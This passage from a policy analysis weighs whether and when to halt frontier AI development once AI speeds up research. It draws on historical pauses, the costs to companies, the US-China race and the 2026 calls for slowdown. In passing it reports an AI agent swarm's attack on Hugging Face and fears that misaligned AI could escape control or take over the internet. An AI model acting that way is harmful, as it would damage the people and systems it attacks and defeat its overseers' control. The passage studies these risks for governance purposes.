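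### Deciding when to restart

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and a consensus that their methods would work for superintelligence. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Carlsmith would instead let development resume in steps, with a new safety decision before each one. Researchers would need to show only that the next system was safe enough to build, and a mistake would be less likely to release all the accumulated progress at once.

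Carlsmith also warns against setting the standard too high, because waiting has risks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence could eliminate both risks, another year's halt would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks a halt could easily achieve this each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. By this reasoning, a halt should end when another year of safety work would no longer reduce the risk by that much, even if some risk remains.

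Someone would also have to judge whether development could safely restart. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's safety case and keep the company's methods secret. This would be harder for an international body, because the US would expect any secrets it shared to reach China, and a leak would also help illicit projects. Carlsmith sees no easy solution. Countries could share their methods freely, but the leading country would then give up part of its advantage. The problem affects any international halt that is meant to end, and a treaty that postponed solving it might leave nobody able to approve a restart.

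### The case for waiting

The best argument for a later halt is that time is scarce and becomes more valuable. If the US can stop for only a year before China catches up, a month used now is not available later. As AI becomes more capable, each new system poses more risk, but AI can also help more with alignment and governance. Suppose AI doubles safety researchers' output at the milestone and would multiply it by five later. A six-month halt would then produce a year's worth of safety research at the milestone, but two and a half years' worth later. The AI Futures Project, which supports early action, agrees that time late in a takeoff is worth more.

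Researchers would also learn from later models which dangers are real. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) noted in August 2026 that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. It also thought fully automated research might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since strengthened the evidence for acceleration, but not the evidence about its consequences. If researchers stopped now, they might spend the halt preparing for the wrong failures, because they would have no stronger models to test their expectations against.

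If a company kept buying chips and improving its algorithms through a one-year halt, its effective compute would jump about elevenfold at the restart, at the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give. That jump would skip the intermediate models in which warning signs might have appeared. A ban on large training runs would also reward anyone who found methods that needed less compute, and small developers, who are harder to monitor, could use those methods too. The AI Futures Project compares unused chips to dry tinder and worries about them most in long international halts, because more would accumulate before an agreement collapsed.

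Supporters of an early halt can answer the stockpile objection by extending the halt to algorithm work and chip purchases. Far less would then accumulate, as the table of six-month halts shows. When the halt ends, a regulator could limit the first new training run to a fraction of the available compute and raise the limit in stages.

They can also point out that a milestone halt already involves some waiting. By the time AI has doubled the pace of research, it is already a capable researcher, and a well-designed halt would let it keep working on safety problems like the one Anthropic gave its agents. Whether to wait for better help depends on whether AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that it will, because early systems may be unable to solve the hard problems and more capable ones may be misaligned. Carlsmith is more hopeful and considers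 automated alignment research the main reason to gain time.

Waiting also assumes that people will stop when the better moment comes. The AI Futures Project warns that the government might change its mind, or that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached the planned one. Chips would also have spread further by then, making a treaty harder to enforce. And if security is poor, a country that races ahead may simply give its rivals better models to steal.

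IFP proposes a compromise. If AI research crossed a carefully chosen risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest automated research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The compromise would do less harm than a full halt if the government acted too early, but it would gain less time if the danger were close.

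### Early enough and late enough

Under the proposal for a one-month convention, a well-timed halt must come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over or causing another catastrophe. It must also come before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer influence it, for example by threatening to withhold essential equipment. But it should not come until an intelligence explosion is clearly close enough for politicians to take it seriously, and until AI can help people work out what to do.

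In November 2026, a twofold threshold met some of these conditions better than others. METR had agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, China was months behind, and AI could already help with research and analysis. The threshold was weakest on clarity, because the public could not check most of the evidence that research had accelerated.

There may be no moment that satisfies every condition. If AI progress strongly accelerates itself, the signs may become clear to everyone only after AI is dangerous. A short halt at the milestone that could be extended depending on what investigators find would then be better than a decision to stop for years. It would use up little of a one-year lead and give outsiders time to examine the evidence. But it would have to cover algorithm work and the use of AI in research from the start, or much of the time gained would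 be lost when development resumed.

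## The political and economic cost of halting before visible harm

Even a short, well-designed halt needs political support, and a milestone rule would require that support before any harm is visible. Companies and investors would start losing money immediately, while the benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe that many people had never believed would happen. A halt after an attack is easier to defend because everyone can see the reason for it.

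### Why prevention earns little credit

Some of the best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US government disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. On average, doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters' behaviour leads governments to spend too little on preparedness.

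Storms and floods return often enough for voters to learn from them, so winning support for preventing an unprecedented danger may be even harder. However, few people notice preparedness budgets, while a halt to a leading industry would be front-page news, so voters might be more likely to reward or punish a government for it.

Exposure to disasters doesn't seem to increase support for prevention. People in fire-prone parts of Northern California and on hurricane coasts are no more willing to support preparedness spending than people with little exposure. An AI accident might likewise increase demand for repairs and compensation without persuading people to halt research.

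Disasters can still lead to new policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. They draw attention to a neglected problem and give advocates a chance to promote proposals they may have had ready for years. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, for example, Congress passed an oil pollution law that it had failed to agree on for more than a decade. Birkland also found that organised experts and advocates make a difference. Earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes, which largely lacked such a community pressing for prevention.

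A research speedup is a poor focusing event because it is gradual, hurts nobody and is visible to insiders long before the public. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, was much closer to one. A week later, more than 1,100 AI workers published a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. They singled out automated AI research, although the attack was a hacking incident. In September, state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Supporters of a milestone rule may therefore have to draft it in advance and wait for a different kind of event to get it passed.

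### Nine needless halts out of ten

Suppose that one research acceleration in ten would run away and end in catastrophe, and that a halt always prevents this. Nobody can tell in advance which one it is, so the government halts all ten. Nine of these halts interrupt progress that would have levelled off. The policy is still sound if a catastrophe would do more than ten times as much harm as a halt. If halts work only half the time, a catastrophe would have to do more than 20 times as much harm.

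Even ten successful halts will not repair the policy's reputation, because when a halt works, the public sees no disaster that would show it was needed.

Voters may repeal the rule before it is needed. If each halt has a 90% chance of being needless, the chance that the first three all are is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. So if voters repeal the rule after three apparent false alarms, it will usually be gone before the first acceleration that would have run away.

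The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would make four to seven in ten halts needless, though their estimate applies after full automation.

Officials could defend even a bad halting policy by answering every complaint with the claim that a halt may have averted a disaster. No evidence would then count against the policy, so they should publish in advance what would show that a halt had been unnecessary. For instance, as development restarts in stages, investigators could check whether each improvement is speeding up the next. If the pace of improvement stays steady, the halt was probably a false alarm.

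### Three halts before a catastrophe

In July 1974, before anyone had observed harm from recombinant DNA, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it. The technique, which combines genetic material from different organisms, had already been shown to work. The scientists worried that it could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

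The moratorium mainly burdened molecular biologists, including several who had signed the letter, and no biotechnology industry yet existed to object. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, while still ruling out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year and later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

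In October 2014, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses after a series of laboratory accidents, but without an outbreak. Such research can make a virus more dangerous or contagious in order to study it. Earlier that year, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu. None of these accidents involved the kind of research that was paused.

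The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and officials later exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing proposed experiments one by one. The affected virologists had waited more than three years for it, compared with the seven months between Berg's letter and Asilomar.

Limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, began before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985 but did not agree on any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The 1987 Montreal Protocol then required countries to halve their use of CFCs over roughly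 a decade, although researchers had not yet established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

Chemical companies and their customers bore much of the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, but producers could sell substitutes, and from 1990 richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The restrictions have no planned end. The ozone layer was already clearly damaged when governments signed the protocol in 1987, so the agreement was partly a response to harm, but it came before the large increase in skin cancer that they feared.

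All three cases contradict the claim that societies never stop before a catastrophe. They don't show how often societies do so, because a halt took place in each one. They do suggest why a halt in AI would be harder. The DNA and virus halts affected few people, and the CFC limits left companies with something else to sell. The DNA moratorium is the closest parallel to a milestone halt because a new research ability triggered it, but nobody had yet invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the technique.

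### Who would pay

AI companies' spending commitments make a halt expensive even if customers keep paying. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that the company had about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments would consume all its revenue for about 13 years, so the company is counting on rapid growth.

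Anthropic's revenue had grown about 47% over the previous quarter. If growth had otherwise continued at that rate, a halt that froze revenue for six months would cost the company about $28 billion in sales. This is an extreme case, because growth was already slowing and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and finding new customers during a research halt. Halting together would cost each frontier company much less than halting alone, because no competitor could win customers with a better model.

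A halt gains more time if companies also stop buying chips, but they may still owe money under contracts they have already signed. A government would have to decide whether to let them break those contracts, compensate the suppliers, or let companies use the new chips only to serve customers.

Investors would also lose money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that AI drives roughly 40% of the US stock market and that a third of American wealth is in the same shares. If those shares fell 10%, Americans would lose about 3% of their wealth. A fall in prices is not lost production, and prices could recover after a short halt, but a government would face angry savers well before it could show any benefit.

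Users would keep today's models but wait longer for better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people would die because of a halt, though nobody could identify them or the people a successful halt had saved.

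### Bessent's objection

Governments fear losing ground to rivals. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* reports that he has put the American lead at only three to six months. A six-month halt by the US alone would erase that lead if China kept its pace.

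A one-month halt would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, so Bessent's figures are a stronger argument against a long unilateral halt than against a brief one. The AI Futures Project also expects Chinese progress to slow if American companies stop producing models for Chinese developers to learn from.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Boak 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*), and he wants the government's help with international coordination. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes. Both replies reflect a fear that the winner may not control what it builds. An American system that escapes control could harm Americans as much as a Chinese one, so Bessent's argument is much stronger if the main danger is how a hostile government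 would use AI rather than misaligned AI itself.

It also matters whether China would refuse to pause, and the US has done little to find out. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that he wanted safe development and more cooperation with China (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). By November the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke recounted in December that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later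 in November, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

Some Chinese writers mistrust a slowdown for the opposite reason. A September commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down. It describes international coordination, compulsory standards and outside audits as ways to lock in an industrial lead by law, and urges China to keep its own pace. A halt by the US alone would narrow the gap and could let China overtake it, as Bessent fears, while an equal halt would preserve the gap and keep China in second place, as this writer fears. A treaty might therefore have to offer China something else, such as a share in the benefits of the most advanced systems.

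### What the 2026 calls for slowing asked for

Most of the year's well-known appeals came before any catastrophe, but they asked for much less than a milestone halt. In its June essay, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

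In its essay, Anthropic said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led. A credible pause would have to involve several companies in more than one country, and specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Anthropic left all three open. It also warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that countries took decades to build the trust and inspections behind earlier arms treaties. Without a system for coordinating and verifying a pause, Anthropic's offer to pause has no practical effect.

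The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help build that system by supporting "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

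The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But their reasoning was close to the case for a milestone trigger. OpenAI's statement on the letter, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that acceleration alone may one day be so great that the world needs to slow AI down, and does not say that harm must come first.

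Some of the sharpest doubts came from signatories. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the new controls would not become excessive. The many signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want to be able to slow down, but weak evidence that they would support any particular trigger.

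On 6 September Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. According to Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki also writes there that he expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

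The Huxiu commentary finds a contradiction in Pachocki's position. He admits that monitoring is becoming less reliable, yet wants to use automated AI researchers to solve alignment, which means trusting systems that people cannot fully check. He also thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models is defence against other dangerous AI, which is an argument for racing. The criticism is fair, though Pachocki could reply that slower progress would give people more time to check the AI's work. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, observes that OpenAI warned about automated research on the same day it published a figure for how much of it the company does, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday.

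In his essay six days later, Amodei cited both a research milestone and a visible incident to make his case. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

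Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned so little from the models of the time about the dangerous ones to come. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

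President Trump dismissed the proposals two days later as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A halt that depended on one person's judgement could start quickly, but it could also end if that person's opinion of AI changed.

The most far-reaching demand came in November, when Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. A court order would take the decision to halt away from the companies, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. The case could also make executives more reluctant to speak openly, because if warnings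 become evidence in court, a company's lawyers will advise against giving them. That could weaken milestone rules, which depend heavily on what companies disclose.

### The charge of self-interest

Many critics suspect that AI companies call for restraint because it would help them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The company was leading the race, was preparing to sell shares, and wanted governments to require tests that it already carried out. Karpf suggests that Amodei would delay the share sale if he were worried enough.

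In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs the protection of an industry with very few competitors unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) treats Amodei's slowdown plan as designed to fail. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks that Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

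Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He argues that coordinated pacing would have the advantage of preserving companies' commercial position and the American lead. Limiting every developer's pace does help whichever one is ahead. Companies' conduct can also conflict with their public appeals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

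However, a claim can be true whatever the motive for making it, and some people have given the same warning against their own interests. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The critics' case is therefore strongest against letting the companies choose the remedy.

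A milestone halt would be a useful test of sincerity because the leading company would lose the most from it. Berg and his colleagues passed a similar test when they postponed experiments in their own field. Anthropic also gave something up when it delayed training for six weeks, but far less than it would have by halting its research. In November Amodei still considered a pause undesirable, partly because he believes that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the company to decide when that condition is met.

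### What polls can and cannot settle

Opinion polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 US adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. In total, 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development.

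The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 US adults that autumn. About 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only after it was proven safe and controllable, or never, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute published the poll with an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it was reliably safe. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that the public generally agreed with the letter.

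Both polls predate the events of 2026, and neither included a question about halting useful, well-behaved systems because research had reached a certain speed. They also didn't mention the downsides of a halt, and someone who favours caution in a survey might feel differently if it meant a smaller pension or a Chinese lead. In a more informative poll, pollsters would name the trigger, explain that nothing had yet gone wrong, and state how long the halt would last and what its downsides might be. They could ask half the respondents about the same halt after a serious attack, to measure how much support depends on visible harm.

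Protests against data centres show that opposition to AI can have practical effects. The Huxiu commentary cites a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres locally, and says this opposition has led to several projects being cancelled. But a data centre is a visible local nuisance, so the protests are weak evidence of support for halting research.

### Ways to make an early halt politically possible

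One way to reduce opposition is to agree on the rule before anyone knows when it will apply or which company will be ahead. It would also give officials a prepared answer in a crisis, as Birkland's work recommends and Sawyer hopes. The ozone case shows how an advance commitment can work. In 1975 the chemical company Du Pont publicly promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In early 1988 three US senators asked it to keep its promise. Du Pont first refused, then announced a phase-out weeks later, after a scientific panel reported wider ozone losses.

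The promise did not bind Du Pont, which judged the evidence for itself until public pressure became too strong. The company was also developing substitutes. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests that voluntary promises are unreliable in a competitive industry. A law would be harder to drop, though companies could still lobby to change it as the milestone approached.

Short first halts would reduce the time lost to false alarms. Suppose ten alarms, nine of them false, each lead to a six-month halt, for a total of 60 months. If each halt lasted one month at first, and investigators could clear six of the false alarms in that time, only four halts would run to six months and the total would fall to 30 months. However, investigators might also wrongly clear the dangerous case. A month would also be too short for an assessment like METR's, which took eleven weeks, unless evaluators were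 already inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which makes a short halt more practical there.

Outside judges would answer much of the charge of self-interest if they had real authority. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for more serious and binding regulation of AI, like the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. Karpf doubts that evaluators invited in by a company can be such a check. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires their presence and threatens heavy fines. If AI evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

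METR's work at Anthropic is a partial answer. METR publicly suggested a higher speedup than Anthropic had and objected to the company's wording, but its access depended on Anthropic's consent. A government could require access by law, fund evaluators through an industry-wide levy, and make them wait before joining a company they had assessed. The judges would also need protection from politicians. They would take the blame for needless halts and get little credit for useful ones, so an official who could be dismissed after one false alarm would have a strong reason to wait for visible harm.

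A company that fears stopping alone can offer to pause on the condition that its rivals do too. Each company may prefer a common slowdown to a race but still want to continue if it expects the others to. Anthropic's offer to pause if its competitors verifiably do so would remove part of that problem, but if every company makes the same offer, they could all wait for someone else to begin.

The Montreal Protocol avoided this deadlock by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining late costly. An AI agreement could likewise start automatically once the developers who had signed controlled most frontier computing power, and it could limit chip sales to the rest. It would have to include both American and Chinese companies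 to answer Bessent, and inspectors would need a way to find hidden training and research. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support, so companies that wanted to stop together might need government permission first.
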